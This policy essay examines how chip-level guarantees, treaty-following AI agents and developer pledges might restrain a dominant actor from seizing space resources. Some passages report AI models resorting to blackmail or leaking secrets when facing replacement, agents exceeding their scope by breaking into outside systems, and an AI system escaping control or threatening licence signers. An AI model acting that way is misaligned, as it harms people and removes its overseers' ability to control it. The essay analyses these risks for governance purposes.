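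Ikenberry's comparison of two regions suggests that a dominant state's need for willing partners matters at least as much as expected decline in whether it binds itself. After the Second World War, the United States was dominant in East Asia but bound itself less there than in Europe, mostly through separate agreements with individual countries, because it wanted less from the region. In Europe, it hoped to unite the continent and support democratic governments, which it could not achieve by force. Even there, Ikenberry describes the restraints on American policy as minimal. An actor with a decisive AI advantage would therefore have to want something that only willing partners could provide before it would bind itself. For example, it could make people obey, but if it wanted them to regard its rule as legitimate, it would have to treat them in a way they could accept.

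Ikenberry argues that democracies bind themselves more credibly than other states. At the peace settlement of 1815, a proposed general guarantee of security failed mainly because the governments involved could not make binding commitments, and he gives Tsar Alexander's highly personal foreign policy as the most visible example. A company controlled by one person would also have trouble making credible commitments, as would an AI system whose values nobody could inspect, even if the system sincerely meant to keep its promises.

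Leaders may also expect to lose office while their country stays dominant. A president with two years left, or a party that fears the next election, may want rules that limit what their successors can do. Either could therefore favour a ban on probes even if certain that no foreign rival would ever catch up.

### Rulers who disagree or are unsure

This kind of restraint depends on the dominant actor still having internal politics. Ikenberry says the openness of American politics helps make the country's power predictable. Many people take part in decisions, so sudden changes are less likely, and foreign governments can try to influence policy in Washington. A programme to settle other stars would need money, factories and launch sites, which would give its opponents several chances to stop it.

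But Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. Computing power might make this worse. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that those who could spend the most on running AI would have access to greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. The faction with the largest computing budget could then outplan its domestic opponents, and internal division might disappear soon after the foreign threat.

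A ruler with no opponents left would still face moral uncertainty. An actor that waits can always launch later, but nobody can recall a probe travelling near the speed of light. Suppose the actor would gain 100 from launching if its values are sound and lose 100 if launching is a terrible mistake, and that it could find out which by waiting, which would reduce the gain by 1%. It should launch at once only if it is more than 99% sure of its values. If a rival might use the delay to take half the stars, waiting would reduce the gain by 50%, and the actor should launch at once if it is more than two-thirds sure. A decisive advantage removes the rival, so a dominant actor can take its doubts more seriously than competitors in a race can.

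This argument supports a pause on interstellar missions well, but it gives much less support to the ban on appropriation within the solar system, where mines and factories are easier to abandon. It also requires an actor that has doubts. An AI system built to pursue one fixed goal may not doubt that goal, and a ruler surrounded by machines that flatter him could soon lose his doubts.

An actor that dominated the solar system would also have a more selfish reason to wait, because the colonies it sent out could become rivals and end its dominance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that colonies would slowly grow apart from the society that founded them, and that nobody could discipline them from far away. News of a conquest in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. If physics allows it, a reckless colony could set off false vacuum decay, which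 would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The essay suggests delaying expansion until people understand such dangers better and have agreed on rules for a night-watchman AI. Every probe would carry this AI, a very capable system confined to enforcing a few prohibitions. The risk of creating rivals would give a dominant actor a strong interest in controlling launches, though it might be content to ban everyone else's and send only probes it trusted.

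Doubts about the size of its lead might restrain it for a shorter time. Suppose an actor thinks it equally likely that others would punish four out of five breaches or that they could not punish any, so it puts the overall chance of punishment at 40%. If it occupies one minor asteroid and nobody responds, it should lower its estimate for the next breach to 13%, and after a second unpunished breach to 3%. In the earlier numerical example, the actor preferred to break the rule once this chance fell below one in three, so a single test would be enough. A careful actor would allow for the possibility that its rivals were ignoring one asteroid but would fight over a hundred, and it would learn less from their failure to respond. Governments that wanted to keep it uncertain would still have to respond to small breaches, including many that they would rather overlook.

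## The view that limits can be built into chips and AI systems

Governments might overlook a small breach of the restraint rules, or be too weak to respond to a large one. A limit built into a machine would prevent the breach, so nobody would have to punish it. Such a limit could restrain even an actor that no longer feared its rivals, if the actor could neither remove the limit nor do without the machine. Engineers could build these limits into the chips that run advanced AI or train them into the AI systems.

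### How a chip can report and limit its use

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip that reports what the chip is doing or limits what its owner can do with it. Most depend on each chip having a secure identity. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key for signing messages, and anyone can then check that a message came from that chip without learning the key.

A trusted server at a known place can verify the rough location of a chip with an identity by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 20 milliseconds shows the chip is at most 3,000 kilometres from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that this has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

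*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each chip attaches a signed receipt to its results, stating how much computation they took. Adding up the receipts would show that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how it did the training. The company could also account for all of its chips' time, including idle time, to prove that it had not also run a forbidden job.

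A licence goes further, because a chip that needs one stops working when the licence expires. A regulator could shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its chips' licences. An expiry date is much more reliable than a remote stop signal, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the signal.

All this assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor could enforce rules as well as report on the chip, and the rules could be updated as technology changed. An update might need only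 the owner's signature, or it might need the signatures of several governments. The chip would have to install the latest update about every three months or stop working.

An owner could also use a FlexHEG to bind itself. It would lock its chips to a rule that it could not remove for a fixed period, and let others check that the rule was in place. Its promise to follow the rule would be credible for as long as the period lasted and it needed those chips.

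The United States and China would each distrust a device that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. They also suggest that inspectors test perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail. If somebody slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, but with 100 doctored devices the chance would be below 10%. This is a weakness because a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful AI model.

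### What existed by late 2026

Location checks are the closest to routine use. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains that Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. Nvidia planned to make the tool optional for customers, but according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company will now require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what it will do to providers that refuse.

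The US Chip Security Act would require some way of knowing where exported chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that inspections or sworn statements would also satisfy the bill, so it does not require a new feature in the chip. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements potentially unworkable, but one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass.

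The bill would let the government find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Full FlexHEGs are further away. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as conceptual and recommends working on simpler licences in parallel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers cheaper versions that change a chip's software or reuse its network hardware. These might be ready sooner, but a powerful state would find them easier to defeat.

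All of this work is about smuggling or dangerous AI. None of it was designed to keep anyone away from an asteroid.

### From computation to spacecraft

Chip limits could help enforce the restraint rules only where an actor needs a great deal of computation. Designing a self-replicating probe probably requires that much, because nobody yet knows how to build one. But a spacecraft can leave the solar system without an AI chip, as the Voyager probes did with computers far weaker than a modern phone.

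Limits could first be applied during research. If human engineers would need a century to design such a probe, an actor who wanted one sooner would have to train AI systems that could design it faster. FlexHEGs could cap the computation used to train a model, or require several governments to approve each large training run. These limits would also hold back medicine and every other field where such a model might be useful. Governments might accept them out of fear of the AI, but would be unlikely to do so just to uphold Article II.

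Once a model has been trained, FlexHEGs could keep it encrypted so that it ran only on approved chips with approved safeguards. One safeguard could make the model refuse to design settlement probes, while the rest of the economy used the same model freely. But the chip could not itself detect that a model was designing a probe, so it would be enforcing a limit built into the model.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable work only if the computations themselves differ. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the owner wants to repair them or exploit them. A simulation of an automated factory in a desert might look much like one of a factory on an asteroid, and a scientific probe and a settlement probe need similar engines. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should always be allowed to run certain common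 simulations, to reduce the power that licence issuers have over chip owners. An engineer could use some of these simulations for acceptable or unacceptable work.

Industry in space is a better target because it would need computing power on site. Signals take between about 10 and 35 minutes to reach the main asteroid belt, too long for a controller on Earth to operate a robot in real time. Even a chip on the Moon would take more than two seconds to respond to a server on Earth, so it could not be passed off as a chip on Earth. Governments could therefore set AI chips to stop working beyond a certain distance unless they were specially licensed, which would make a large, unannounced mining operation much harder to run.

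An expiring licence would be even more effective against a probe that depended on it. If the probe travelled at 99% of the speed of light, a renewal sent three months after launch would catch up with it 25 years after launch. Governments would have to either grant a licence for the whole voyage, which amounts to approving the mission, or let the chip shut down on the way.

The probe may not need to carry an advanced AI chip. It could carry simple electronics and the plans for better ones, and build its own chips on arrival. Any limit on chips also has to leave out those below some level of performance, and Aarne and Petrie expect that regulators could exempt even powerful gaming processors. A few of those might be enough for a one-kilogram payload. Chip limits could slow the development of self-replicating probes and the growth of industry near the Earth, but they would do little to stop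 the launch of a finished design.

### An actor that makes its own chips

A state that can make advanced chips can make them without the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie admit that nothing in the technology would prevent this, and Petrie and colleagues conclude that even an agreement with automatically enforced rules "could not bind all participants permanently".

The limit would still delay an actor that broke the rules. Suppose the actor has a million restricted chips and can make 100,000 unrestricted ones a month. If its rivals refuse to sign the next update, its old chips stop working within three months. By then it has 300,000 new ones, and it needs another seven months to get back to a million. That would be a serious loss in the middle of a race. But a careful actor would first build up a stock of unrestricted chips and break the rules only when it no longer needed the old ones. Inspectors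 would therefore have to watch every chip factory, including any that the actor built underground or on the Moon.

The power to withhold an update is unusual because it could survive a military defeat. Even a government without an army could refuse to sign. But an actor that could win any war could threaten the people who hold the signing keys, or their country, until they signed. Requiring signatures from ten governments would help only if at least one of them refused despite such threats. The dominant actor could also look for a flaw in the enclosure, destroying thousands of chips while its AI systems learned how to open one. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early versions to be perfectly tamper-proof against somebody with unrestricted access.

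Petrie and colleagues modelled when states would stay in such an agreement. They found it could be stable if quick detection kept a defector's chance of winning at 75% or less, if racing ahead without coordination carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the first condition. If staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, then a defector with a 75% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is barely more than it gets by staying in. A defector that is sure to beat its rivals can expect 1.35, and only a risk of catastrophe above one in three would deter it.

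Eastland reports that the same American defence package would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Such control of the supply chain might keep one possible dominant actor dependent on others for longer, but it would not restrain the United States or an American company. And the more capable an actor's AI was, the sooner it could replace whatever foreign suppliers had withheld. In the earlier inequality, C would be high at the start of an intelligence explosion and then fall quickly.

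### Agents that break agreements for their owners

An AI system can often identify the purpose of the work it is doing, while a chip cannot. A dominant actor that had replaced its engineers and officials with AI could not break the rules if the AI refused to help.

An agent could also care only about its owner's interests, in which case it would break an agreement whenever it expected its owner to gain. Advocates of law-following AI, meaning agents that serve their owners but refuse to act illegally, argue that agents that care only about their owners make it harder to agree now on what people will do once AI is far more capable, for example in colonising space. States and companies can act only through agents, human or artificial, so others have little reason to trust their promises unless they can show that those agents will keep them.

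The advocates give the example of two leading AI firms that consider splitting their future profits, on condition that both take basic safety measures, so that neither has to cut corners to win. But the first firm worries that the second will build an agent to maximise the value of the second firm's shares. That agent could create another that secretly earned money and posted cheques straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the second firm, so the first would have trouble claiming its part even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts. The first firm can foresee all this, so it will probably turn down the deal.

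A promise about space could fail in the same way. A company might promise to leave an asteroid alone while its AI agent set up a mine there through a second agent that officially had no owner. Lawyers could then argue for years about which government, if any, was responsible for the mine.

The proposed remedy is a set of terms that the two firms would add to their deal:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from will follow the law.
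- A neutral third party, sworn to secrecy, may inspect these agents and how the firms develop them.
- The firms will instruct the agents to assume that the agreement binds them, since ordinary contract law might not.
- The firms will have all their agents give full effect to the agreement.
- In a dispute, neither firm will use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to it.
- Both will resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents and their owners.

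The rule on ambiguity would strengthen Article II's ban on appropriation. An agent that could not decide whether covering a small moon with mines was use or appropriation would have to treat it as appropriation. Equal access in disputes would be much harder to secure, because a dominant actor would have to let its opponents use its best AI to argue against it. The advocates don't claim that such a deal would be watertight. It also depends heavily on the inspector, whom a dominant actor could expel.

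### A treaty written for AI agents

Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* builds on work by O'Keefe and others on law-following AI and extends the idea to states. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. Before it acts, it looks for provisions the action might violate, considers how to interpret them, and estimates how likely a breach is. If the risk is above an agreed level, it refuses.

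The agent considers whether the action is lawful, without weighing the consequences of a breach for its government. This makes the proposal relevant to a decisive advantage, because an agent that complied only to spare its government from sanctions would stop complying once nobody could impose any.

Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on new treaties written for AI agents to read, and leave existing treaties for later work. States would therefore probably need a new agreement on space instead of giving their agents the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The new agreement could be far longer than a normal treaty, because an AI agent can read thousands of pages before each decision. Negotiators could list individual asteroids, define how much of a moon one state may mine, and include rules that take effect only once somebody has built a self-replicating machine. But a longer treaty would give governments more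 to disagree about, and those that have argued for decades over the word "appropriation" may not want to define it.

The treaty would also have to state that it covers the agents. Otherwise, an agent might conclude that the treaty does not bind it because it is neither a state nor an official. Lawyers usually look for a human act or omission before they attribute conduct to a state, so a launch that an agent decided on alone might leave no one responsible. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty attribute an agent's conduct to the state deploying it.

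They consider two ways to settle what the text means. One is for agents to apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Those rules also take account of how the parties have applied the treaty since they signed it. This would be awkward for Article II, because a government could cite the Artemis Accords to defend its mines, although the practice of some parties does not prove that all of them agree.

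A dominant actor might also tamper with the evidence. In 2025, researchers found that a network of pro-Russian websites was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. Somebody could flood the internet with legal commentary on asteroids just as easily. The agents could rely only on a protected archive, but someone would have to control it.

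The alternative is a special tribunal with the last word on interpretation. It could rule on hypothetical cases, such as a mine that covers 90% of an asteroid, so that agents would have precedents before a real case arose. It would also deal with a problem that the general rules leave open. Governments will want agents that choose the most favourable interpretation a lawyer could defend, and Article II is so vague that this would allow nearly everything. But a dominant actor could pressure the tribunal's members or have its friends appointed.

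Other states would need to know that an agent followed the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing the model running in a data centre with an approved copy, monitoring how much energy it uses, or having agents connect regularly to a certified server that spot-checks their legal judgments. Testers could also give the agents difficult cases until every party was satisfied with the answers. None of this would detect a second, unrestricted model in a secret data centre. Since developers replace their models every few months, inspectors would also have to start again each time, unless the old model could ensure that its successor followed the treaty too. Maas and Olasunkanmi are wary of that solution because the old model would need a dangerous amount of authority.

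The proposal lists as an open question what would happen if a government withdrew from the treaty. If agents follow only the treaties that currently bind their government, the government can withdraw, and its agents will start on the forbidden project as soon as the notice period ends. Negotiators could require agents to keep following the treaty for twenty years after a withdrawal, and approved chips could be designed to run only agents with that requirement. A government might agree to this while it was unsure of winning the AI race. But if it won, it could make its own chips, and then nothing outside the agents would hold it to the twenty years.

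### An order to launch a probe

Suppose a dominant government orders a treaty-following agent to send a self-replicating probe to a star ten light years away. If the agent follows only the 1967 treaty, it will find no objection to the launch itself, but it will have to consider what the probe will do when it arrives. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that self-copying factories amount to appropriation. It will refuse if the agreed limit on the chance of a violation is 10%, but go ahead if the government was free to set the limit and chose 50%.

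A rule that banned launches without international approval would be much easier to follow. The agent would only have to check for the signatures of the governments concerned. If the rule exempted scientific missions, the agent would still have to judge which missions qualified, because the government could describe its factories as a way to make telescopes on site.

The government could also divide the work among agents, so that one designs an engine, another works on self-repairing machines, and a third books a rocket for an unspecified payload. Each could reasonably conclude that its own task was legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that agents in a group might each pass responsibility to the others, even if all of them could see that the whole project was illegal. To prevent this, each agent would need a duty to ask what its work was for, and to refuse if it got no answer. That duty would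 also obstruct legitimate work in the many cases where the secrecy was innocent.

The agent on board the probe would also struggle to keep up with new agreements and rulings, as a good interpreter should. News from Earth would take ten years to reach the star, and the agent could wait twenty for the answer to a question, so it would have to act mostly on the text it had when it left. Its descendants might run factories for millennia under rules that nobody on Earth remembered, or might copy the rules with errors. The proposal to put a night-watchman AI on every probe is one attempt to solve these problems.

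If the dominant actor were a firm, its government would have to legally require the firm's AI agents to follow the treaty, and the firm could ignore that law. The treaty would restrain the firm only if its agents already followed the treaty and the firm could not make them stop.

### What developers tell their models about power

Some AI developers already publish the principles they use to train their models. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The models are to consider whether a person is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts, voters and the press, and acts openly. AI models might replace soldiers and officials, some of whom would have refused to help with such a seizure, and Anthropic wants its models to refuse too.

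This is the closest existing equivalent to a built-in limit on a dominant actor, and it covers the developer itself. It is less clear whether it covers asteroid mining. A model would probably recognise a military coup as illegitimate. If a company asked it to plan a mine on an uninhabited asteroid, it might well treat the request as an ordinary business project that took nothing from anyone, and it might do the same for each of the next thousand asteroids. To refuse, it would have to recognise that the mines together could give the company more power than all governments combined. Developers could add an explicit reference to the restraint rules in an afternoon, which would make that much easier for the model to recognise.

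Developers could also quickly remove such a limit, because they write their own specifications, train their models on them and can revise them whenever they like. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models but not to every specialised one, so a government customer might get a model with different instructions. Publishing a specification helps because outsiders would notice if a passage disappeared, but Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that publication does not prove that the models in use were trained on it.

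### Whether agents stay within their limits

A limit that works most of the time may not be enough. If an agent wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 unlawful orders, and its mistakes are independent, an owner who rewords an order 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it through. The owner needs to succeed only once, because nobody can recall a probe once it has launched. Keeping records of earlier refusals would help if the owner could not delete them.

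Agents have become fairly good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In another experiment, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary law, but when the researchers asked how they had arrived at their answers, they found that the models had not used that method. A treaty-following agent could likewise justify a launch with an excellent argument that had little to do with why it approved the launch. As agents become better at legal argument than their supervisors, the supervisors will find it harder to tell a sound argument from a rationalisation.

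An AI system may also know a rule and still break it. In tests that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, several leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often against direct orders. During 2026, leading developers disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded the scope they were given, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' systems during tests. These agents were working on ordinary assignments, not attempting conquest, and none had been trained to follow a treaty. Their behaviour is strong evidence against relying on instructions alone, but weaker evidence about what developers could achieve if they spent years training and testing an agent to obey a single prohibition.

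The incidents also matter because an agent that exceeds its scope might start a forbidden project that its government never ordered. Other governments could not easily tell such an accident from a deliberate breach, and they might assume it was deliberate. Agents may also be more willing than people to carry out a deliberate breach. Experiments on delegation have found that machines comply with requests to cheat far more often than human agents do. A government that replaced its space engineers with ordinary AI agents would probably face fewer refusals than it does today. Treaty-following agents would have to make up for those lost refusals before they made the restraint rules any safer.

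### If the AI system is the dominant actor

If the AI system acts on its own account, nobody gives it unlawful orders or retrains it to accept them, so the main threat to a treaty-following agent disappears. If its developers had succeeded in making it follow the treaty, it might keep the restraint rules more faithfully than any government, because it would not need to win elections or satisfy generals.

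Compliance would then depend on whether the built-in limits worked. A system that had escaped human control would already have broken at least one limit, which suggests the others might fail too. Even if it followed the treaty, it might do so in a way the drafters never intended, for instance by reading a ban on appropriation by states as permission for everyone else. A tribunal could correct that reading only if the system accepted the ruling.

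Limits built into chips would help for a short time at most. As long as people controlled the chips' licences, they could let them expire, and an AI system would lose its computers even if it rejected the treaty. This threat would work on a system that has no cities or trade to lose, which is one of the better arguments for FlexHEGs. But the system could persuade or threaten the people who sign the licences, or build chips that need no licence. It would have a strong reason to do so early, before it did anything else that people might object to.

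A system that kept the rules perfectly could also stop people from changing them. People might one day agree to settle other stars and amend the treaty to allow it. If the system kept following the old text, they would have no way to make it recognise the amendment.

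## The view that AI developers can bind themselves by pledge

A company that trains a limit into its AI models can also train it out, so outsiders have to rely on the company's promise to leave it there. Some researchers think such promises could bind a developer if it made them while it was still weaker than the courts. No AI developer seems to have promised anything about asteroids or interstellar probes, so the evidence on whether pledges hold comes from promises about money and safety, several of which the developers have dropped.

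### Why an early promise is cheap

Before anyone knows which company will lead, each company gives up very little by promising what it will do if it becomes the leader. A company with a 1% chance of winning expects to give up only 1% of what the winner would owe. If its rivals sign too, it also gains some protection in case one of them wins.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) estimates what it would cost a firm to promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Its example is a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, the paper estimates the cost of signing at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a rate of exactly 10%, the cost is closer to $1 billion, which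 a large technology company could still afford. If the firm waited until it had a 50% chance of earning those profits within five years, the same promise would cost about $1.5 trillion.

Company law also gives developers a reason to sign early. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge their decisions by what the directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues compare the promise with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when an investor could have valued the whole company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but the grant was reasonable when the company made it. By the same logic, directors may lawfully promise away a windfall while it is remote, but might breach their duties by doing so once it is likely.

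O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in a longer report of the same title, accept that a firm should become less willing to sign as its prospects improve. Signing is therefore slight evidence that a firm does not expect to dominate, and the firm whose promise matters most has the most reason not to make it. They suggest that a firm with better prospects could promise a smaller share. That works for money, but a partial promise not to launch self-replicating probes would be worth little, because one probe can make more.

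A company that owns no rockets would give up little by promising restraint over asteroids. That is a good reason to ask for the promise now, but it also makes the company's agreement weak evidence that it would keep the promise later.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract under which an AI company would donate part of its profits if they became enormous. The trigger is the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output. The table shows what a firm would pay if it earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output would be $268 trillion on the OECD projection that O'Keefe and colleagues use.

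| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share owed | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned enough to reach the 20% bracket.

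The 1% bracket brings in little money, but it has a legal purpose, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The company will also have practice in paying, and the people who spend the money will have had time to agree how before the sums become large.

The company would sign the contract with a distributor, a body that spends the money for the public good and could sue if the company didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the promise even if the distributor gave nothing in return, because courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. Shareholders who objected would generally have three years from the signing to challenge it, so a lawsuit filed when the windfall arrived would probably fail. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider giving an outside party the right to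 monitor and sue the managers of a fund that distributes the money. Usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers, and they have little incentive to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that owed large sums under the Windfall Clause would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might win every lawsuit, find unforeseen loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But they admit that the Clause cannot secure the rule of law by itself. A later essay, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that the law lacks satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks its promise, which would be a weakness even where the courts still had power over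 the developer.

The Clause also shares out only profits, not control, so a company could pay everything it owed and still occupy the whole asteroid belt. A pledge about space would have to restrict what the company does. Such a restriction is harder to write into a contract than a payment, and it is harder for a court to remedy a breach.

### What became of earlier promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, provided the project was safety-conscious and shared OpenAI's values. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met the description and work out the details case by case.

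It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out new commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). One of them is adaptability, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes as explicitly reserving the right to change course. But the old Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later. It contains the closest thing to a space pledge that OpenAI has published, a commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A company could cite that line against a rush to claim asteroids, or decide that mining an uninhabited asteroid does not concentrate power.

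OpenAI's limit on its investors' returns was a firmer promise because it was part of the company's structure. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents this cap as a safeguard against the temptation to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

In 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. It said in its announcement that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AI companies. This is a reasonable argument about the industry in 2025. But it also means that OpenAI gave up a safeguard against dominance because dominance looked unlikely, which is when such a safeguard is easiest to keep.

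According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit foundation now has 26% of the shares, and would receive more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. This arrangement would differ most from the original profit cap in the most extreme outcomes. If investors had put in $10 billion under the original cap and the company eventually paid out $100 trillion, the investors would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit nearly all the rest. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit would receive $26 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares brought. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

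Outsiders with legal powers over OpenAI could change the terms of its restructuring, though the company still removed its profit cap. Its first plan, in December 2024, led to legal challenges, including one from co-founder Elon Musk. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that a revised plan left the nonprofit in control. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* adds that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the deal, which followed months of scrutiny and concessions.

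In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The wording was softer than many people remember. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

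Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company had issued three more versions by 26 May. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI laboratories worthless.

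Both companies gave up their promises because they had rivals. A dominant actor would have none, so by their own reasoning it could cap its returns or pause. But it would have to make the promise again, when nobody could demand it. A pledge that took effect only once every leading developer had signed would address the complaint about unilateral commitments, provided no developer could withdraw on its own.

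### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could notice if it began to design settlement probes, if they were allowed to look beyond the safety of its models. However, a company that no longer had anyone to fear could dismiss the evaluators.

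Later that month, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists "police yourselves" among the accord's terms.

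The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord most fully. The quoted passages mention cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems, but not space. The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a law could give someone the right to enforce them.

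Outsiders can at least read the accord. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government had developed an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. It was still unpublished three months later, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. A promise that only the company and the government have seen cannot reassure anyone else, and other countries would need a lot of reassurance about one concerning space.

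The table compares the legal position of each promise.

| Promise | Who could change it | Who could sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist | OpenAI | The Charter names nobody; an attorney general might act to protect the charity's purpose |
| OpenAI's cap on returns | OpenAI, within its contracts with investors and under the eye of two attorneys general | The nonprofit or an attorney general |
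| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Probably nobody, unless a law required the company to follow its published policy |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, within any contract with the evaluators | The evaluators at most, if they had a contract |
| White House accord | The signatories | Nobody |

In each case, the company that made the promise had a large say in whether to keep it. The record is therefore strong evidence that developers will drop inconvenient promises when the law allows it. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a contract like the Windfall Clause, which an outsider could enforce and which no leading developer seems to have signed.

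### SpaceX and the "free planet"

Most AI developers would have to hire or build rockets before they could break the restraint rules, so a launch company could refuse to help them. SpaceX now owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Elon Musk runs both companies. Because SpaceX has its own rockets, it wouldn't have to ask anyone else for a launch.

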